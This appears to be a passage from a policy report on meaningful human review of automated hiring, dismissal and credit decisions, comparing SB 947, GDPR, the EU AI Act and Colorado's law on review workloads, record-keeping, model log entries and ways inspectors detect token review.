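| Her supervisor had her training new staff every afternoon | No, it would look like idleness | The supervisor |
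| She was recovering from an injury | No | Her personnel file, or the woman herself |

The criticism is therefore too strong for the first row, since raw data can expose a mistake in the calculation, but it is right about the last two. The records accurately show that she scanned fewer items, and a manager who looks at nothing else will confirm a dismissal that makes no sense. Michigan's fraud investigators had the same problem when they confirmed findings using the agency's own averaged wages.

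SB 947 forbids the employer to use an output that the reviewer considers incomplete, but a reviewer who never looks beyond the system is unlikely to discover what it left out. If the manager asked the woman before deciding, the manager would learn all four explanations, or at least where to look. The law doesn't require employers to have that conversation, but they can choose to.

Two other rules may push employers towards a fuller review. In legal proceedings, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it complied. Notes of an interview are better proof than a second look at the scanner data. California's privacy regulations, which SB 947 leaves in place, count a review as human involvement only if the reviewer analyses the output alongside other relevant information. A large employer that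 checks only the system's data could probably satisfy SB 947 and still owe the employee the duties that those regulations attach to automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

The word "primarily" is a bigger weakness, because the statute doesn't define it. A manager who glances at an old appraisal may decide that the score was only one factor, in which case the employer doesn't have to corroborate anything or send the notice. Without the notice, the employee may never learn that there was a score, so nobody will ask the employer for proof.

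### How many reviews does each rule require?

The rules lead to very different workloads for the company with 1,000 staff. The table uses assumed review times of ten minutes for an application and half an hour for a contested rejection. If software alone chooses the 500 people to interview, it rejects 7,500 of the applicants it scored, and 5% of those rejected are assumed to ask for a review. All 60 disciplinary cases rest primarily on the software.

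| Rule | What people review | Reviews a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, a person involved in every hiring decision | Every scored application | 8,000 | 1,333 |
| UK, automated hiring with safeguards | Contested rejections | 375 | 188 |
| SB 947, with interviews and files (three hours each) | Disciplinary and dismissal cases | 60 | 180 |
| SB 947, with the system's data only (15 minutes each) | The same cases | 60 | 15 |

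Properly reviewing every disciplinary case takes about as long as answering the contested rejections, and less than a seventh as long as reading all the applications. At $40 an hour, the company would save $6,600 a year by choosing the 15-minute version of SB 947, but the legal fees from one wrongful dismissal could easily exceed that.

In the EU, the company would need to review all 8,000 applications unless it had an exception, and the 60 disciplinary cases as well. California requires much less in hiring, because SB 947 doesn't cover it and the privacy regulations exempt many hiring tools from the opt-out and appeal duties. A California employer may therefore need a person to review every dismissal that relies on software but none of its rejections of job applicants.

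### When the vacancy has gone

An employee who wins an appeal against dismissal can often get the job back, though perhaps after weeks without pay. A rejected applicant who wins may find that someone else has already started the job. Colorado's deadlines allow an employer 30 days to explain an adverse outcome and another 45 to finish a review. An applicant who requests the review as soon as she gets the explanation could therefore wait 75 days in total, and many employers will have filled the post by then.

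An employer can avoid much of this by sending rejections before interviews begin and keeping some places free. If a fifth of the 375 applicants who contest their rejection succeed, the company needs 75 interviews on top of its 500. If it handles the appeals after hiring, it can offer those 75 people only a place in the next round. That is worth something in a graduate scheme that recruits every year, but very little when a small firm is hiring one accountant.

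Many of the employers in the ICO's study already had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on. But most of the privacy information it saw was not specific enough, and employers often gave only a general description of the tool or a reference to its supplier's privacy policy. Candidates knew about the tool because they had just taken its test, but might not have known that it could reject them by itself.

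The value of a rejection notice depends on what the tool measured. If the employer tells a driver that it found no forklift licence in her application, she can send a copy, and a recruiter can quickly correct the mistake. Some tools in the ICO's study instead scored personality traits such as adaptability. An applicant told that she scored three out of ten for adaptability has no document to send, and the recruiter has no obvious way to tell whether the score is wrong. An employer that wants its appeals to correct errors would do better to screen on facts that applicants can check.

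## Which records does each arrangement have to leave?

When an employer makes a decision, it has to record which facts it used and whether a recruiter read the application. Otherwise, the applicant can't find out that the employer used a mistaken fact and correct it, and a regulator can't tell whether a recruiter read her application.

Someone who complains usually wants her own file, including the data, the score, the reasons and any reviewer's notes. A court wants much the same, and will probably trust a note written on the day of the decision more than a manager's memory two years later. An inspector is more interested in the whole operation and can sometimes learn a lot from the staff rota. For example, if one officer confirmed 200 refusals in a seven-hour day, each refusal got about two minutes on average.

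Per-decision review can leave a reviewer's entry for every decision. Under tiered review, the organisation also has to keep its sorting rule and thresholds, because there are no reviewer's entries for the files that nobody read. An appeal produces a request and a reply, but the appeals officer can't reconsider much unless the organisation kept the original output. A notice shows what the organisation told someone, but the organisation also needs the calculation behind its reasons to show that they were true.

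*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would identify the reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems are escalated. Many companies also have a retention policy but can't prove that it covers the AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

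### How long must an organisation keep them?

| Law | What to keep | Minimum period | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Evidence of compliance, including an impact assessment | No fixed period | Now |
| US credit law (Regulation B) | The application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice with any reasons | 25 months after the notice, or 12 for most business credit | Now |
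| California, privacy requests | Each request and the response | 24 months | Now |
| California, risk assessments | Every version of the assessment | Five years, or as long as the processing continues if that is longer | Now for new uses, by 31 December 2027 for uses that began before 2026 |
| California, employment discrimination rules | Applications, selection criteria and data from automated systems | Four years | Now |
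| Colorado | Whatever is reasonably necessary to show compliance | Three years after the decision | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, logs | Logs that the high-risk system generates | Six months | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, fundamental-rights assessment | The assessment, with updates | No fixed period | From 2 December 2027 |

The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. They must carry out an impact assessment before they base significant decisions on extensive automated evaluation. The Article 29 Working Party pointed out that this includes partly automated decisions, and it expects the assessment to record where people take part. A bank whose officers read every file therefore still needs an assessment. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the bank should set a period for keeping each file that covers likely complaints, and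 then delete it.

The logs required by the AI Act are of limited use for checking reviewers. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, the logs help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and they support monitoring by the developer and the deployer. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who verified a result. A bank could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to show that anyone read a refusal.

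Developers and deployers must each keep the logs that they control. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets a minimum of six months, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. For a scholarship that runs for three years, six months is probably too short. Banks and insurers keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Technical standards may eventually settle what a good log contains, but the only finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems concerned quality management, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

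Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary employer with hiring software doesn't need one. The assessment describes who the system will affect, the risks to them, the human oversight and the complaint procedure, and the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, reduced duplication with the GDPR assessment. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lets a deployer refer to that assessment or copy parts of it.

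In California, a business must assess the risks before it starts a high-risk use of personal information (Future of Privacy Forum, *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief*, 2025). It must repeat the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. The first summaries are due by 1 April 2028, and regulators can demand a full report within 30 days (Clearwater, *CCPA's New Era*).

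California's separate rule on privacy requests (Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11, § 7101) requires a log to include only the date, nature and manner of each request, the date and nature of the response, and the basis for any denial. An appeals officer could complete this log even after denying every request without reviewing the files.

Colorado doesn't prescribe a form for these records, but its General Assembly gave version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material mitigation changes as examples of what a deployer might keep. Version identifiers matter because, as Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observe in *LAAF*, the system a regulator inspects may not be the one that runs the following week. Developers must also keep their own compliance records for three years from the date they created each one.

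Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must generally give a business 60 days to correct a violation that seems correctable, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A business can send a late notice within that time, but it can't write a contemporaneous note about a review from last year. But inspections may be rare, since the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

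### Which arrangement satisfies which law?

The table below assumes that software scores people and refuses some of them, that any human review is meaningful, and that the organisation uses only the arrangement named. The record-keeping duties above apply in addition to those in the table. The AI Act column covers high-risk uses.

| | GDPR | UK GDPR | EU AI Act | California | Colorado | US credit law |
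|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision review | Enough (Article 22(1)) | Enough (Article 22A) | Enough with additions: notice (Article 26(11)) | Enough (section 7001, definition of ADMT) | Enough with additions: notice and review on request (sections 6-1-1704 and 1705) | Enough with additions: reasons (Regulation B, section 1002.9) |
| Tiered review | Not enough for unread files without an exception (Article 22(2)) | Enough with additions: safeguards for unread files (Article 22C) | Enough with additions: notice (Article 26(11)) | Enough with additions: notice, access, and opt-out or appeal for unread files (sections 7220 to 7222) | Enough with additions: notice and review on request (sections 6-1-1704 and 1705) | Enough with additions: reasons (section 1002.9) |
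| Appeal | Not enough without an exception (Article 22(2)) | Enough with additions: information about the decision (Article 22C) | Not enough (Article 26(2)) | Enough with additions: notice and access (sections 7220 and 7222) | Enough with additions: notice (section 6-1-1704) | Enough with additions: reasons (section 1002.9) |
| Notice | Not enough (Article 22) | Not enough (Article 22C) | Not enough (Article 26(2)) | Not enough (section 7221) | Not enough (section 6-1-1705) | Enough, if it gives specific reasons (section 1002.9) |

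Several of these cells are arguable. An EU lender that tried to avoid Article 22 by having people read every refusal and letting software approve the rest would still need an exception for the approvals, because the article also covers favourable decisions and an automated approval can create a contract. In practice, the lender would have less trouble, since few applicants complain about being approved.

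Tiered review satisfies the AI Act only if the developer's instructions, which deployers must follow under Article 26(1), don't require a person to approve each result. Appeals alone seem insufficient because the Act calls for people to oversee the system while it runs, and appeals officers see only contested cases. A deployer could ask these officers to monitor a sample of other decisions, but it would then be using tiered review as well.

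The "enough" rating for per-decision review in California depends on evidence, because a business that says its reviewers keep it outside the ADMT rules will probably have to prove it. Colorado's act covers software only if it materially influences a decision. Good notes from an independent review could help show that it didn't, which would raise the Colorado rating from "enough with additions" to "enough". In hiring, the notes could also help rebut the presumption of influence, which comes from the attorney general's November rules, not the act. Colorado also exempts many health-care organisations from most of the act and treats insurers that follow the state's separate insurance rules as compliant.

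Notice can sometimes be enough where the table shows otherwise. California exempts certain hiring and admissions tools from the opt-out and appeal duties but still requires notice and access to information. In Colorado, a deployer can omit human review if it isn't commercially reasonable but must still tell people how to correct their data.

### A model entry for one decision

Suppose an officer reviews the loan refusal with the score of 583 before the letter goes out. The software has treated the applicant's return from parental leave as the start of a new job. The entry might read:

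| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Credit model 4.2, threshold 600 |
| Reviewer | Officer 17, authorised to approve loans up to €15,000, last trained in September |
| File opened | 10:02 |
| Evidence consulted | Credit file, six months of bank transactions, phone call to the applicant, employment contract she emailed at 10:11 |
| Reviewer's own judgment | Approve. Income was low during parental leave and is now back to normal. Recorded at 10:14 |
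| Output shown | Score 583, refuse. Main reasons: income and two months in current job. Displayed at 10:15 |
| Final outcome | Approved at 10:19, overriding the software |
| Time spent | 17 minutes |
| Reason | The contract shows six years with the employer, not two months. Corrected score: 603 |
| Follow-up | Fault reported to the model team, with a request to search for other applicants returning from leave |

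The order of the times is the most valuable part of the record, because it shows that the officer recorded a judgment before seeing the score. The bank's system should hide the score until the officer has recorded that judgment. It should also record the times itself, because an officer entering them by hand could overstate how long the review took. If the officer later changes the first judgment, the system should keep both versions.

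The Colorado Department of Law included a similar list in its August draft rules for reviews that people request after an adverse outcome. The draft would have required deployers to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the timestamps, the primary evidence available, the reviewer's access to information about the software, the result and a written justification. The adopted rules may differ.

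That draft had a field for the evidence available to the reviewer, so a contract that nobody read would count as available evidence. It had no field for what the reviewer opened, or for the reviewer's judgment before seeing the output. A deployer can easily add both fields, and they would help to show whether the reviewer simply accepted the software's output.

### How can an inspector recognise token review?

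A single entry can look fine even if the reviewer confirms every automated decision. The pattern shows up when someone compares hundreds of entries. People usually ask for the override rate first.

In the benefits agency example, the software is wrong in 2% of 100,000 decisions. A perfect reviewer would override only those 2%. The agency's actual reviewers catch half the errors and wrongly override 1% of correct decisions, so their override rate is 1.98%. The two rates are almost the same, but the perfect reviewer removes all 2,000 errors and the actual reviewers reduce the total by 20. Someone who overrode 2% of decisions at random would correct about 40 errors and create about 1,960.

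A low override rate alone does not show whether a reviewer checked the files. If the software is wrong in 1 of 1,000 decisions on average, there is a 61% chance that a batch of 500 files contains no errors. A careful reviewer of an error-free batch would have the same override rate, zero, as a colleague who approved every file without opening it.

Time per case helps to distinguish them. An inspector should ask for the median or the full distribution, because an average can mislead. A reviewer who spends an hour on one file in twenty and three seconds on each of the others averages about three minutes per file. Very short times can show that nobody read the evidence, as they did at Cigna. Long times don't prove that somebody read it, because an officer can leave a file open while doing something else.

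It is also worth checking which documents reviewers opened before confirming a refusal, and how often their first judgments matched the hidden score. If one officer's judgments match far more often than everyone else's, that officer may have found the score on another screen.

Planted errors are the best test, because the organisation knows the right answer. Two officers could each override one file in 500 even though one catches 14 of 20 planted errors and the other catches only one, and the override rate would not show the difference. The results should also include correct decisions that reviewers wrongly changed.

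In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK regulator ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. It also expects organisations to record their sampling method, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. Recording the target before the test matters because a manager who first sees a detection rate of 35% may then decide that the goal was 30%.

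The ICO also asks for a log of overrides with reasons. This log would be empty for a reviewer who never disagreed with the software, which is the reviewer an inspector most wants to know about. Under the toolkit, organisations should also log review decisions and what reviewers considered in making them. That log should include decisions that confirm the software's output.

These figures are personal data about employees, and they can distort the work. If a manager requires at least ten minutes per file, some officers will leave easy files open. Rewarding overrides carries a similar risk. A careless reviewer can also reverse a decision, although Colorado's August draft said that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". When the agency's officers read all the refusals, 180 of their 1,180 reversals are mistakes.

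### Claiming a review that didn't happen

A company that tells customers "a specialist reviewed your application" is making a factual claim, and consumer law applies to it whether or not any AI law does. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A false claim of review plausibly matters to customers' choices because it can discourage them from appealing.

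Public cases about this exact claim seem rare, but the FTC has pursued a company over other reviews that didn't take place. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping more than 1,000 annual checks it had told the public it carried out. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

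State attorneys general can bring similar cases. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's claims about the accuracy of its software, which summarises hospital records. The company denied wrongdoing. In Colorado, violating the new act, including by failing to keep the required records, is itself a deceptive trade practice. Individuals can't sue under the act, but they keep their existing legal rights.

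Private contracts create a risk too. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let part of a class action against UnitedHealth continue. The plaintiffs allege that an algorithm in effect decided when UnitedHealth would stop paying for patients' post-hospital care, although the plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Records of what UnitedHealth's doctors read would be central evidence for either side.

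California's SB 947 will make written claims of review more common from July 2027, because employers that rely primarily on software to dismiss someone will have to state that a person corroborated the output. The simplest way to keep these claims accurate is to generate them from the review log. If the log shows that an officer opened the bank statements and confirmed the refusal on 4 March, the letter can include those details. If the log shows only a click, the letter should omit the claim, and someone should ask why the officer clicked.

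### Does this just reward paperwork?

Record-keeping takes time that reviewers could spend on files. Writing for two minutes about each of the 20,000 refusals would take the agency's officers 667 hours and cost about $27,000. In the same time, they could read another 3,333 files at 12 minutes each.

An organisation can also keep good records of bad decisions. Michigan's fraud investigators could have documented every case thoroughly and still confirmed thousands of wrong findings, because they were following the agency's faulty method of averaging wages. Organisations have a legal motive to keep thorough records. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) describes an Austrian ruling in which the court counted record-keeping among the controls that weighed against calling a decision solely automated. The court also counted training, routine human scrutiny and discussing results with the people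 concerned, so records alone might not have been enough.

Written reasons are becoming weaker evidence that a reviewer examined the file, because a reviewer can ask a language model to write a convincing justification even when neither has examined the file properly. An inspector can check for this by looking for facts that appear in the original documents but not in the software's summary. If none of fifty justifications contains such a fact, the reviewers probably worked from the summary.

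There is too little research to tell how much documentation helps. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. They found that the governance literature measures neither oversight nor redress, and that researchers have argued for most proposed mechanisms without measuring them.

Token review is very hard to detect without records. A doctor's signature on a Cigna denial looked the same whether the doctor had spent ten minutes or one second on it. ProPublica could report an average of 1.2 seconds per claim only because internal documents showed how many claims the doctors denied and how quickly. If Cigna had kept only the signatures, patients would have had little evidence beyond the word of former employees.

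The complaint therefore applies most to long written reasons and least to records that software can make. The agency could log versions, times and opened documents automatically, and ask officers to spend 15 seconds noting their own judgment on every refusal. It could require two minutes of written reasons only for overrides and a random tenth of confirmations. That would take about 185 hours instead of 667 and cost about $7,400, which leaves money for planted errors. Where a law requires a written justification for every review, as Colorado's draft did for appeals, officers would also have to write reasons for the remaining confirmations.
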